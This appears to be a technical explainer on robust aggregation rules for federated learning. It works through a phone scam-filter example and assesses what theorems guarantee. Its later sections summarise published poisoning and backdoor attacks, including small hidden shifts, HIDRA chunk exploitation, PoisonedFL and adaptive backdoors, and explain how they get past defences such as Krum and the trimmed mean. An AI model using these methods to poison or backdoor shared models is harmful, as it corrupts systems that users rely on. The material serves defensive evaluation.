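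In experiments by Gaucher and colleagues, the loss leveled off above its minimum, and higher still when there were more bad clients or when honest clients' data differed more. A better aggregation rule can reduce this error but not eliminate it. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable for any algorithm when honest clients' data differ, and that such differences can also lower the share of bad clients any algorithm can tolerate.

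The strong claim in the example case allows the filter's miss rate for scams to be at most 2 percentage points higher than the audited version's. The theorem limits the size of a gradient, which doesn't determine the miss rate. Two models with equally small gradients can have different error rates, so the developer needs test results to connect the rule's guarantee to the claim.

The theorem gives even less protection against a backdoor. It bounds the loss on honest clients' data, which may never include the attacker's trigger. Suppose no honest phone has received a message containing a certain odd phrase. A filter that passes every message with that phrase then has the same loss on honest clients' data as one that doesn't. The backdoored filter could satisfy the bound even if the first term were zero. The limit on a single round doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because an attacker can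 still make small changes to many parameters at once.

A targeted attack that makes the model miss scams imitating one small bank can escape in a similar way, because such rare messages barely affect the average loss.

In the assurance case, the developer could therefore write: "In any round with at most 5 bad phones among the 50, each parameter of the combined update is within 0.92 honest standard deviations of the honest mean." The theorem fully supports that claim, but a claim that the filter contains no backdoor needs separate evidence.

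### What the rules cost

Every rule in the table needs the individual updates, so a developer who uses secure aggregation would need a way to compute the rule without exposing those updates to the server. The rules differ more in how much computation they require. According to Allouah and colleagues, computation for the coordinate-wise median grows in proportion to the number of clients, and the trimmed mean needs only slightly more. Krum, MultiKrum and nearest neighbour mixing compare every pair of updates. The 1,225 pairs from 50 phones are manageable, but 500 phones produce 124,750. The geometric median takes longer the more precisely the server computes it.

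Some rules are practical only with few participants. *Minimum diameter averaging* searches for the most tightly packed set of *n* − *f* updates, and with 50 phones and *f* = 5 there are 2,118,760 possible sets. Filtering along directions of variance avoids this search, but the computation it needs can grow faster than the number of parameters, which matters for a large model.

Robust rules can also make the model less accurate when nobody is attacking. Suppose the fifth phone in the earlier example is honest and sends 1.2 instead of −11. The mean of the five values is 1.2, but the median and the trimmed mean both give 1.1, and Krum gives 1.0. All three results are farther than the mean from the 2.0 sent by one phone, whose owner may simply receive different scams.

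In the example with 45 zeros and five ones, the right answer is 0.1 if all 50 phones are honest, but any (*f*, *ν*)-robust rule set to tolerate five bad phones has to output 0. Similarly, if only five phones in a round have owners who write in a particular language, those phones could have no influence on the parameters that matter for that language. González and colleagues warn that robust rules can discard honest updates as outliers when clients' data differ widely, which harms training. Parsa and colleagues add that removing clients can leave some categories of data underrepresented among the remaining clients.

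Another drawback of Krum is that it keeps only one phone's update and discards what the other 49 learned. MultiKrum keeps most of the updates, and Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which it trained faster and resisted attacks better than Krum.

The loss in accuracy depends on the data. In the MNIST experiment, plain averaging reached 98% without attackers, but Allouah and colleagues give no matching figure for the robust rules. The developer of the example system can measure this loss by training one filter with plain averaging and another with the robust rule, both without simulated attackers, and comparing how many scams each misses. The comparison should include separate results for each bank and each language.

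For this system, the trimmed mean is a sensible rule to test first. It takes little compute, its proven *ν* is low, and its limit on each parameter is easy to state in an assurance case. The MNIST results are a good reason to also test it with nearest neighbour mixing. If the developer adopts mixing, the case can no longer cite a *ν* of 0.84, because the proven value for the combination is 1.64.

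## Checking the assumptions behind the guarantee

If at most 5 of the 50 phones in the round are bad, the trimmed mean keeps each parameter of the combined update within 0.92 honest standard deviations of the honest mean. Guarantees about the finished model depend on several more conditions. An assurance case should state whether the developer has measured, indirectly bounded or only assumed each one. The table does this for the example system.

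| Assumption | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 of the 50 clients are bad | Bounded indirectly | The server can't count bad phones, but the developer can make it hard to enrol many of them and calculate how many are likely to land in one round |
| Honest clients' gradients differ by a limited amount | Mostly assumed | Tests on phones known to be honest can disprove a proposed limit but can't prove it for all phones |
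| The random variation in each client's gradient is known | Measured for some phones, assumed for the rest | The developer can repeat the training on known phones with different samples of their data |
| Each client has one stable identity | Assumed for phones | A consortium of hospitals can check its members' signatures, but the server doesn't address phones by name |
| Enough honest clients take part in each round | Partly measured | The server can count replies, but not honest replies |
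| The server sees each client's update | Measured | The developer can read this off the system's design |

### How different honest clients can be

The simplest theorems assume that the variance of honest clients' gradients never exceeds a fixed number *G*², whatever the model's parameters are. This assumption fails even for very simple models. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest clients and a single parameter *θ*. One client's gradient is *θ* and the other's is always 0, so their variance is *θ*²/4, which has no upper limit.

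They use a looser condition, called *(G,B)-heterogeneity*. Honest clients satisfy it if, for every possible setting of the model's parameters,

variance of honest gradients ≤ *G*² + *B*² × (length of the mean honest gradient)²

*G*² accounts for disagreement that remains even where the honest clients' average loss is lowest. *B*² allows the disagreement to grow as the model moves away from that point. In the two-client example, the mean gradient is *θ*/2 and its square is *θ*²/4, so the condition holds with *G* = 0 and *B*² = 1.

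Allouah and colleagues proved that no training method can give a meaningful guarantee once the attacker share reaches 1/(2 + *B*²). This limit is 25% when *B*² = 2, 10% when *B*² = 8, and 1% when *B*² = 98. Earlier theory put the limit at 50% for all data, which is correct only when *B* = 0.

The proof relies on two situations in which the server receives the same updates. In both, 40 of the 50 phones have almost flat losses with a minimum at 0, five have steep losses with a minimum at 0, and five have equally steep losses with a minimum at some distant point *z*. If the five phones with a minimum at *z* are malicious, the best model for the honest phones is 0. If the five steep phones with a minimum at 0 are malicious instead, the best model is somewhere between 0 and *z*, and it moves closer to *z* as the 40 losses get flatter. The server's answer must therefore be wrong in at least one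 case. *B* limits how flat the 40 losses can be compared with the steep ones. Once the attacker share reaches 1/(2 + *B*²), that limit is too weak, and *z* can be arbitrarily far from 0.

Below the limit, some error is still unavoidable. For *f* bad clients among *n*, there are always honest datasets on which any method ends with

squared gradient of the honest loss ≥ (*G*²/4) × *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*)

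The table applies both results to the example system.

| *B*² | Attacker share at which guarantees end | Smallest guaranteed squared gradient with 5 bad clients in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *G*²/32 |
| 2 | 25% | *G*²/24 |
| 7 | 11% | *G*²/4 |
| 8 | 10% | No guarantee |
| 98 | 1% | No guarantee |

The unavoidable error grows sixfold as *B*² rises from 2 to 7, although the number of attackers stays the same. These are worst cases, and the error for a particular set of phones may be smaller.

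The proofs for actual aggregation rules cover only much smaller values of *B*². Allouah and colleagues show that when every client computes its gradient on all its data, the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, approaches at most *νG*²/(1 − *νB*²), where *ν* is the rule's robustness coefficient. This holds only if *νB*² is below 1. For the trimmed mean, *ν* is 0.84, so *B*² has to be below 1.19. Adding nearest neighbour mixing lowers the limit to 0.61, while clipping around a running estimate raises it to 3.5. If the true *B*² is 5, none of these proofs shows that the example system's training works, though nobody has proved that it fails.

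Experiments also show that training can fail when attackers make up well under 50% of clients. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine bad clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians, each with nearest neighbour mixing. Training failed to converge under every rule once more than a quarter of the clients were bad.

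### Measuring heterogeneity without knowing who is honest

The definition of (*G*,*B*)-heterogeneity covers only honest clients, and the server doesn't know which clients those are. Gaucher and colleagues point out that bad clients are indistinguishable from honest ones with outlying losses. If the server instead measures heterogeneity across all 50 phones, the attackers influence the measurement.

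Suppose the 45 honest phones have gradients with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1, and *G* is negligible. The variance is 25 times the squared mean, so *B*² is at least 25 and no guarantee holds once attackers make up 3.7% of the phones. Five attackers then each send 2.2, which is only two standard deviations above the honest mean. Across all 50 phones, the mean becomes 0.4 and the variance 1.26. The ratio of variance to squared mean drops to 7.9, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the system can tolerate 10% attackers.

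For a single round, though, the developer can avoid this problem. Adding five updates to 45 honest ones can't reduce the variance by more than a tenth, so the honest variance is at most 50/45 of the variance across all 50 phones. Combined with the trimmed mean's guarantee, this puts each parameter within 0.97 standard deviations of the honest mean, where the standard deviation is measured across all 50 phones. The attackers can increase that standard deviation, but the developer will see that it is large. This bound still assumes at most five bad phones, but it doesn't assume anything about heterogeneity. It gives no information about *B*, so it doesn't extend to the finished model.

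Another approach is to derive a limit on *B*² from the type of model. If the honest clients' average loss curves upwards in every direction, Gaucher and colleagues give a worst-case limit of 2(*L*/*μ* − 1), where *L* is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss and *μ* is the smallest curvature of their average loss. An *L*/*μ* of 5 keeps *B*² at or below 8, and an *L*/*μ* of 50 keeps it at or below 98.

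The developer can sometimes calculate *L* and *μ* without knowing who is honest. If the shared model were a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs features of a message, and each message's features were scaled to a length of 1, its loss would have a curvature of at most 0.25. Developers usually add a small penalty on large parameters, which might add a curvature of 0.0001 in every direction. The ratio *L*/*μ* would then be 2,501 and the limit on *B*² would be 5,000, so the proof would cover one bad client in about 5,000. This bound is valid but useless for rounds of 50 clients. Developers generally can't calculate even this bound for neural networks, because their losses don't have the required shape.

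Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derive heterogeneity from the data. For linear regression, they show that *G*² depends on how much the clients' true models differ and on noise in the labels. The quantity that plays the role of *B*² shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. An operator of industrial sensors could therefore reduce it by collecting more readings, but phones can't collect more examples of scams on demand. The proof also assumes that every client's inputs have the same variances and correlations, which is unlikely for phones in different countries.

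### Using a vetted cohort

The most practical remedy is to measure a group of clients that the developer has good reason to trust, such as phones it has issued to paid volunteers. Allouah and colleagues describe a procedure that would suit such a group. They trained a model on only honest clients, then took 101 models along a straight line between a distant starting point and the trained model. At each one, they computed the variance of the clients' gradients and the length of the mean gradient. They then tried 100 values of *B*², found the *G*² each one required, and kept the pair that gave the smallest error bound.

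This check is a heuristic because the condition has to hold for every possible model, and the check covers only 101. The result can therefore be too low but not too high. If the check on the volunteers' phones shows that *B*² must be at least 10, the developer knows that no method can guarantee protection against 5 bad phones in 50. A result of 1 would be encouraging but would not prove that the limit holds for untested models.

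The volunteers may also be more alike than the users they represent. Suppose 10% of users receive scams mainly in a second language, but only 1% of the volunteers do. Suppose also that gradients within each language group have a variance of 1 and that the groups' means are 5 apart. The variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25 among all users and 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 = 1.25 among the volunteers, so the developer would underestimate the users' variance by a factor of 2.6.

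Recruiting volunteers in proportion to language, country and number of messages would reduce this error. It can't correct for differences the developer hasn't thought of, and people who agree to have their messages studied may receive different messages from those who refuse. Scams also change, so a measurement gradually becomes less useful. The case should give the date of the measurement and the make-up of the volunteer group, and state as an assumption that the volunteers are representative.

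### Misjudging the number of bad clients

The trimmed mean, Krum and several other rules need a setting for how many bad clients to tolerate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when this setting is wrong. If it is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, if four attackers send extremely high values and the trimmed mean removes only three values from each end, one extreme value stays in the average.

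If an aggregation rule is set to tolerate more bad clients than there are, it discards information from honest ones. When *f* of *n* clients are actually bad, a rule set to tolerate *f̂* has a worst-case squared error of at least *f̂*/(*n* − *f* − *f̂*) times the variance among honest clients. With 50 honest phones and no attackers, this lower bound is 0.11 times the variance for a rule set to tolerate 5 bad clients, 0.25 times for 10 and 0.67 times for 20.

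Chen and colleagues measured the effect by using the trimmed mean to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten categories of picture. They divided the data among 16 clients, and in some runs four of the clients sent random numbers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where 10% is no better than guessing.

| Bad clients the rule tolerates | None bad, very different data | None bad, similar data | Four bad, very different data | Four bad, similar data |
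|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Setting the rule to tolerate seven bad clients when there are none lowers accuracy by 2.4 points if clients have similar data and by 22 points if their data are very different. In both cases, setting the number even one below the actual number of bad clients ruins training. The attack was crude, so the table is weak evidence of how well the rule would resist a skilled attacker, but it does show how much the setting reduces accuracy when nobody attacks.

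A developer should therefore set the number above the highest plausible count, then check how much accuracy this loses on its own data. Raising the setting from 5 to 10 as a precaution could make the example system miss many more scams in less common languages. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians don't need this setting, but their proven *ν* is higher.

### Noise, identities and participation

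A phone usually trains on small random batches of its data, so its gradient varies by chance. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) assumes, as many others do, that this variance stays below a fixed limit for every client and every model. The limit matters because an attacker can hide a small push within the noise and repeat it every round. Some proofs assume instead that no gradient exceeds a fixed length. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption is false even for simple quadratic losses. A developer should check which assumption a cited theorem makes.

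Clients can reduce the noise with *momentum*, a running average of their own gradients over many rounds. This works for a hospital that takes part in every round. A phone in the example system takes part about once every four years, so it has nothing recent to average. Larger batches help, but only if the phone holds enough messages.

Momentum is one reason why a server needs to know which client sent each update. Gaucher and colleagues note that when gradients are noisy, a server can reach the best possible error only if it can tell which updates came from the same client. Proofs also assume that an attacker can't impersonate another client. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, state explicitly that bad clients may collude and adapt but cannot impersonate others. When the clients are phones, the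 developer needs evidence from the enrolment process before relying on either assumption.

Otsuka and colleagues observe that most proofs also assume every client takes part in every round. When the server samples clients, a round may by chance contain too many bad ones. Honest phones can also lose their connection while the attacker's phones stay online. If five honest phones drop out of a round of 50 that includes five bad ones, the share of bad phones rises from 10% to 11%, and *B*² has to be below 7 instead of 8. The server should therefore discard any round with fewer replies than the guarantee assumes.

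Otsuka and colleagues offer a remedy for sampled rounds. The server stores each client's latest momentum and combines the stored values with the new ones, so bad clients supply a minority of the combined values as long as they are a minority overall. This gave the best accuracy in their experiments when 20% of clients were bad and only 10% took part in each round. The method requires stable identities, updates that the server can see, and stored values that are not too old. In the example system, only one phone in 40,000 takes part in each round, so most of the stored values would be years out of date.

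### Secure aggregation hides what robust rules need

Secure aggregation conflicts with the assumption that the server sees individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two phones have updates of 1.0 and 1.2 and agree on 7. They send 8.0 and −5.8, and the server learns only that the sum is 2.2. It can't sort the updates, find the middle one or measure the distance between them.

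To get round this, each client can prove that its hidden update meets a condition. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system in which clients prove that their updates do not exceed a set length. The server rejects clients without a valid proof and learns the sum of the remaining updates. The protocol needs three exchanges of messages regardless of the number of clients, whereas the best earlier system with the same protection needed more as clients were added.

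This gives the developer only norm bounding. Five attackers among 50 can all send updates of the maximum length in the same direction, and the server will add them in without detecting the attack. As with any norm bounding, the developer can cite a limit on the attackers' contribution in the case, but no value of *ν*. Ma and colleagues also chose their test settings for at most 5% bad clients, half the share the example system must tolerate. Their privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol.

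Other proofs check the server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system in which the server excludes updates that point in an unusual direction, then proves that it applied this rule correctly. Outsiders can verify the proof without seeing the updates or learning how many the server rejected. This could help an auditor who doubts that the developer runs the rule described in the case. Hiding the number of rejections makes it harder for attackers to learn from their failures, but it also deprives the auditor of a warning sign.

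*Secret sharing* lets the server compare updates without seeing them. Each client chooses a straight line that equals its update at *x* = 0 and gives each of the other clients one point on it. For an update of 1.1, a client might choose the line 1.1 + 3*x* and hand out 4.1 and 7.1, the values at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. A second client with an update of 0.7 might choose 0.7 − 2*x* and hand out −1.3 and −3.3. One point reveals nothing about either update. Subtracting the second client's values from the first's gives 5.4 and 10.4, and the line through these points equals 0.4 at *x* = 0, the difference between the two updates.

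*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) builds a full protocol on this idea. The server learns the distances between updates, and between the averages that nearest neighbour mixing produces, but not the updates. These distances are enough to run Krum with mixing, which keeps its proven robustness. The protocol can also run MultiKrum with mixing, for which Egger and Bitar knew of no such proof. Distances aren't enough for the trimmed mean, which needs the order of the values for each parameter. With 50 clients, 5 of them bad, the protocol stays private as long as at most 19 clients pool what they know and none of them colludes with the server.

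The main obstacle is the amount of data. Each client's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, so it is roughly 100 times the size of an update for ten hospitals and 2,500 times for 50 phones. Xiang and colleagues also consider that cryptographic methods require too much computation when combined with robust rules. Secret sharing might suit a small consortium with fast connections, but is a poor fit for phones.

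The last option is to run the aggregation rule in a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware that Google now uses to train Gboard's models. Google's system can run arbitrary programs, so it could in principle apply a robust rule. Daly and colleagues explain that before uploading data, a phone checks a public log for a policy that contains the exact program allowed to process the data. A separate key service, also in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to that program. If the program applied a trimmed mean, an auditor could read the rule in the log.

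Protected hardware has known weaknesses, and the operator still controls when programs start and stop, so it could restore an earlier state and repeat the random selection of clients until it got a group it liked. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes a defence in which several servers must agree on the selected clients and the combined result, and record both in a ledger. The developer also has to decide in advance which figures the program may release. The claim based on measured standard deviations, for example, depends on the spread of the updates in every round, which the program would have to compute inside the hardware and publish in a form that doesn't expose any one phone.

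## Testing the guarantee against attacks that got through

Researchers have repeatedly ruined models that an aggregation rule with a sound proof was supposed to protect. In some of these attacks, the harm built up over many rounds, while the proof limited the harm from only one round. In others, the software didn't run the rule described in the proof, or the attacker caused a kind of harm that the proof doesn't limit. In most of the experiments, the attacker controlled at least 5% of clients, far more than the 0.1% of phones in the example system's claim.

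### Small shifts hidden among honest updates

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that a harmful update can be close to the honest ones, which early work on robust rules had assumed was impossible. Honest updates differ by chance, so an attacker can send values within their usual range and still pull every parameter slightly the wrong way in every round.

Their preprint calculates how far an attacker can shift a median. If the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients, a majority of 26 requires two honest clients whose values lie further out than the attacker's own. The median then lands on the attacker's value. If honest values follow a bell curve, the formula gives the point that 48/50, or 96%, of values fall below, which is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With 5 of 50 clients, the attacker needs 21 honest ones, so the fraction drops to 29/50, or 58%, and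 the shift shrinks to 0.20 standard deviations.

This formula divides by all 50 clients, although only the honest ones follow the bell curve. Dividing by the honest clients alone, finding two clients among 26 gives a fraction of 24/26 and a shift of 1.43, while finding 21 among 45 gives 24/45 and a shift of only 0.08. A developer who simulates the attack should therefore try several sizes of shift.

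Suppose five phones in the example system each send a value 0.20 standard deviations above the honest mean. The trimmed mean drops the extremes and averages the middle 40 values, so the result moves by about 5 × 0.20/40 = 0.025 standard deviations. This is well below the proven limit of 0.92, so the guarantee holds. But late in training, honest updates largely cancel out, and their mean may be only 0.02 standard deviations from zero. A shift of 0.025 in the opposite direction would then reverse the step.

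Huge values would move this trimmed mean further than small shifts would. The server would drop the five bad values and the five honest ones at the other end, which would shift the result by about 0.21 standard deviations if honest values follow a bell curve. But small shifts are harder to notice, and they also work against rules that reject whole updates.

Krum is especially vulnerable because it selects updates that are close to the others. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 2 per parameter, in units of the honest variance. For a malicious update that sits 0.2 standard deviations from the mean in every parameter, the average squared distance to an honest update is only 1.04. Krum therefore scores the malicious update as more typical than an honest one.

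Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients that all had the same kind of data. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. When about 20% of clients shifted their values by one standard deviation, the model lost 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a variant of the trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median. Under plain averaging it lost only 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift.

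The same method can plant a backdoor. With 12 bad clients and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the model gave the attacker's answer for 81% of images containing the trigger under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because one extreme update can corrupt the average.

### Rules that use earlier rounds

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the problem affects a whole class of methods. The class contains every method that would give the same result if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round. The medians, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all belong to it. For any such method, there are simple training problems on which

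final loss − lowest possible loss ≥ a constant × *δσ*²/*μ*

where *δ* is the attacker share, *σ*² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients, and *μ* measures how sharply the loss curves. The error remains however long training continues. In each round the attackers hide a small push within the noise, and the server has no way to connect it with the same clients' earlier pushes.

The proof requires the number of bad clients to be at least 4(1 + log *t*) after *t* rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is about 41, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to 5 bad clients in 50. But Karimireddy and colleagues saw large losses in experiments with 5 bad clients in 25.

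Their remedy combines momentum with clipping. Each client sends

new momentum = (1 − *β*) × new gradient + *β* × old momentum

If *β* is 0.9, this roughly averages the last ten gradients. The random noise partly cancels, so the spread of honest values falls to about 23% of its original size. A shift that is always in the same direction doesn't cancel, so a shift of one original standard deviation, which used to look normal, is now more than four of the new standard deviations from the honest mean.

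The server then clips around a running estimate, starting from the previous round's result, which the paper calls *centred clipping*. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with momentum and up to 10% bad clients, the gradient approaches zero as training continues, provided honest clients all have the same kind of data. On CIFAR-10, centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. Their limit on the error in a single round was very loose. With 10% bad clients, it was 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. Gaucher and colleagues have since proved a far tighter limit for a refined version of the method.

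The experiments also showed that some defences can fail without an attack. The team trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Each of 16 clients used one image at a time. With Krum and both medians, the classifier learned only the two most common digits and never exceeded 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem.

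Momentum helps only if the same clients keep taking part under the same names. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the permanent error affects every method if different clients can be bad in each round. Momentum therefore suits a consortium of hospitals but not the phones in the example system.

### Splitting a large model into chunks

Rules that filter along the direction of greatest variance have a better guarantee for large models because they keep the total error independent of the number of parameters. When a rule treats each parameter separately, attackers can cause a small error in every one, and the total error can grow with the square root of the number of parameters.

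The direction of greatest variance is hard to compute for large models. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that the standard exact method takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. The time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a million parameters would take nearly five years. Practical versions therefore split each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

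The HIDRA attack exploits this shortcut by adding as much error to each chunk as the filter allows. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the chunks, so 1,000 chunks with an error of 1 each have a total error of √1,000, or about 32. With chunking, the error therefore grows with the square root of the model's size, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

With 20% of 100 clients corrupted, HIDRA reduced accuracy in several tests from over 80% to below 10%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing pictures, HIDRA lowered accuracy by more than 70 points with only 5% of clients corrupted. Choudhary and colleagues say a defence designed for HIDRA could detect it, because they made no attempt to hide its signature.

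The theorem for the original rule is correct, but it doesn't cover the chunked version. They also argue that the computing problem is fundamental, since a fast rule of this kind would provide a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance for certain inputs. This problem matters less when few clients take part. The direction of greatest variance among 50 updates is always a combination of those updates, so a server can find it from a 50 × 50 table without splitting the model. Even without chunks, an attacker would have some room to act, because 50 honest updates to a million parameters can vary widely in some directions.

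### Pushing the same way in every round

Many older attacks choose their updates from scratch each round, so their effects partly cancel. If an attacker pushes a parameter by 1 in a random direction 10,000 times, the parameter typically ends up about 100 from where it started, compared with 10,000 if every push goes the same way.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents PoisonedFL, an attack based on this difference. The attacker picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps pushing the parameter that way. The attacker can tell from changes in the shared model whether the server is filtering out the pushes, and makes them smaller if it is. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or any honest client's data. A random direction is enough because moving a trained network far in almost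 any direction ruins it.

The experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so the attacker controlled a sixth of the total. The server picked a tenth of all clients in each round. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, where 10% is no better than guessing. For comparison, it includes results for the small hidden shifts from Baruch and colleagues.

| Defence | No attack | Small hidden shifts | PoisonedFL |
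|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging (no defence) | 65.8 | 65.1 | 10.0 |
| MultiKrum | 65.3 | 65.4 | 10.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5 | 65.7 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3 | 64.8 | 10.0 |
| Norm bounding | 65.0 | 64.0 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust: compares updates with one from the server's own clean data | 65.2 | 65.8 | 11.2 |
| FLAME: removes unusual updates, clips the rest and adds noise | 62.5 | 64.6 | 19.9 |
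| FLCert: trains several models on different groups of clients and takes a vote | 62.1 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| FLDetector: looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time | 65.5 | 62.3 | 10.0 |

The small hidden shifts did almost no damage here, even though they had been highly effective in the 2019 experiments. A developer who tested only that attack would have concluded that all eight defences worked. But PoisonedFL broke all eight on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by at least 15 points in every combination of defence and dataset the team tried. With 60 fake clients instead of 240, it still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except MultiKrum and FLAME.

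FLDetector's failure shows that using information from past rounds isn't enough by itself. FLDetector treats consistent updates as a sign of honesty, and PoisonedFL's updates are very consistent. Xie and colleagues then tried looking for clients whose updates never changed direction, but a little random variation in the attacker's updates defeated that check too. They did not test momentum with centred clipping, so it is unclear whether that defence would hold against PoisonedFL.

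A guarantee for single rounds can't rule out this attack. If each round can move a parameter 0.92 standard deviations from where honest clients would have put it, the total over 10,000 rounds could reach 9,200 standard deviations. The real drift should be smaller because honest clients pull the model back. The convergence theorem from Allouah and colleagues covers all of training, but it assumes that each client computes one gradient on all its data, whereas clients in these experiments trained on small batches.

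The guarantee also depends on the number of fake clients in each round, which varied because clients were selected at random. On average, about 24 of the 144 clients in a round were fake. A rule set to tolerate up to 24 would have faced more than that in many rounds, and its guarantee would not have applied in those rounds.

### Damage at realistic attacker shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that real attackers rarely control so many clients. They put the practical maximum at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only feed bad data to a phone's normal training software, and at 0.01% for those who break into the phone and send crafted updates. The table gives their accuracy results for plain averaging, in per cent.

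| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients train on bad data | 0.01% send crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Robust rules did much better. With norm bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, attacks at these shares lowered accuracy by at most one point on all three datasets. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the drop stayed below one point in most settings. The team also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending crafted updates, to see whether damage built up slowly. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than five points. With 10% of clients compromised, norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, so the rule with the stronger theorem wasn't always better in practice.

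Random selection of clients explains much of this. The FEMNIST experiment had 34,000 clients and selected 50 for each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, about one round in 200 includes at least one of the compromised clients, which is two or three rounds in all of training. At 0.1%, about 24 rounds do, and at 1%, about 200.

Larger rounds weaken this protection for plain averaging. Google's earlier system for Gboard used 6,500 phones per round, so if 0.01% of clients had been compromised, almost half the rounds would have included at least one of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that crafted updates harmed plain averaging more in larger rounds.

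The paper's figures for plain averaging on FEMNIST are also inconsistent. Its introduction reports the losses in the table, but its detailed results give about 2 points for crafted updates and 5 for bad data. The paper also scores each model by its highest accuracy in any round, so if an attacker wrecked the model in round 400, its score would still come from an earlier round. As the paper notes, a single crafted update can stop a model trained with plain averaging from learning anything more, so the high scores don't show that the final model was usable.

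The results for robust rules are more convincing, and they are favorable for the example system. The attacks in the earlier experiments all used at least 1% of clients, so they don't contradict the finding of little damage at 0.1%. But Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote before PoisonedFL existed, and they assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can add fake phones by simulating them on a computer, so the two papers disagree mostly about how easily an attacker can gain clients.

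Small losses can matter too. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% may never learn that it could have reached 85%. In the example system, a loss of two percentage points would use up the whole allowance for missed scams.

There is less evidence for hospitals and banks. In the paper's experiments, bad data from a small share of patients or customers had no effect, even with plain averaging. The experiments did not include crafted updates from a compromised organisation, which the paper considers impractical because members have contracts and professionally maintained software. A consortium of ten hospitals shouldn't rely on that argument alone, since one compromised member would be 10% of its clients.

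### Backdoors remain

All the results from Shejwalkar and colleagues concern untargeted attacks. They acknowledge in an appendix that backdoors are different, citing *Attack of the Tails* (2020), in which Wang and colleagues planted backdoors for inputs unlike those that most clients hold. They say that giving such inputs false labels got a backdoor past the best defences of the time, although the same technique had no effect as an untargeted attack.

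Rare inputs help the attacker because few honest clients can correct the model on them. Suppose one honest phone in 10,000 holds a message with a certain odd phrase. In the example system, about one round in 200 would include such a phone. An attacker with 2,000 phones takes part in one round in 20, so it can teach the model about that phrase ten times as often as honest users do. The robust rule may admit the attacker's update because nothing else about it is unusual.

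More recent attacks adapt to the defence. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, simulated ten clients, one of them malicious. After each round, the attacker checks whether the shared model has picked up the backdoor and, if it hasn't, makes the next update look more ordinary. On CIFAR-10, this raised the backdoor's success rate from 3% to 100% under Krum and from 1% to 83% under MultiKrum, but only from 18% to 29% under the coordinate-wise median. A test with only ordinary poisoned data would have made Krum and MultiKrum look much safer than the median.

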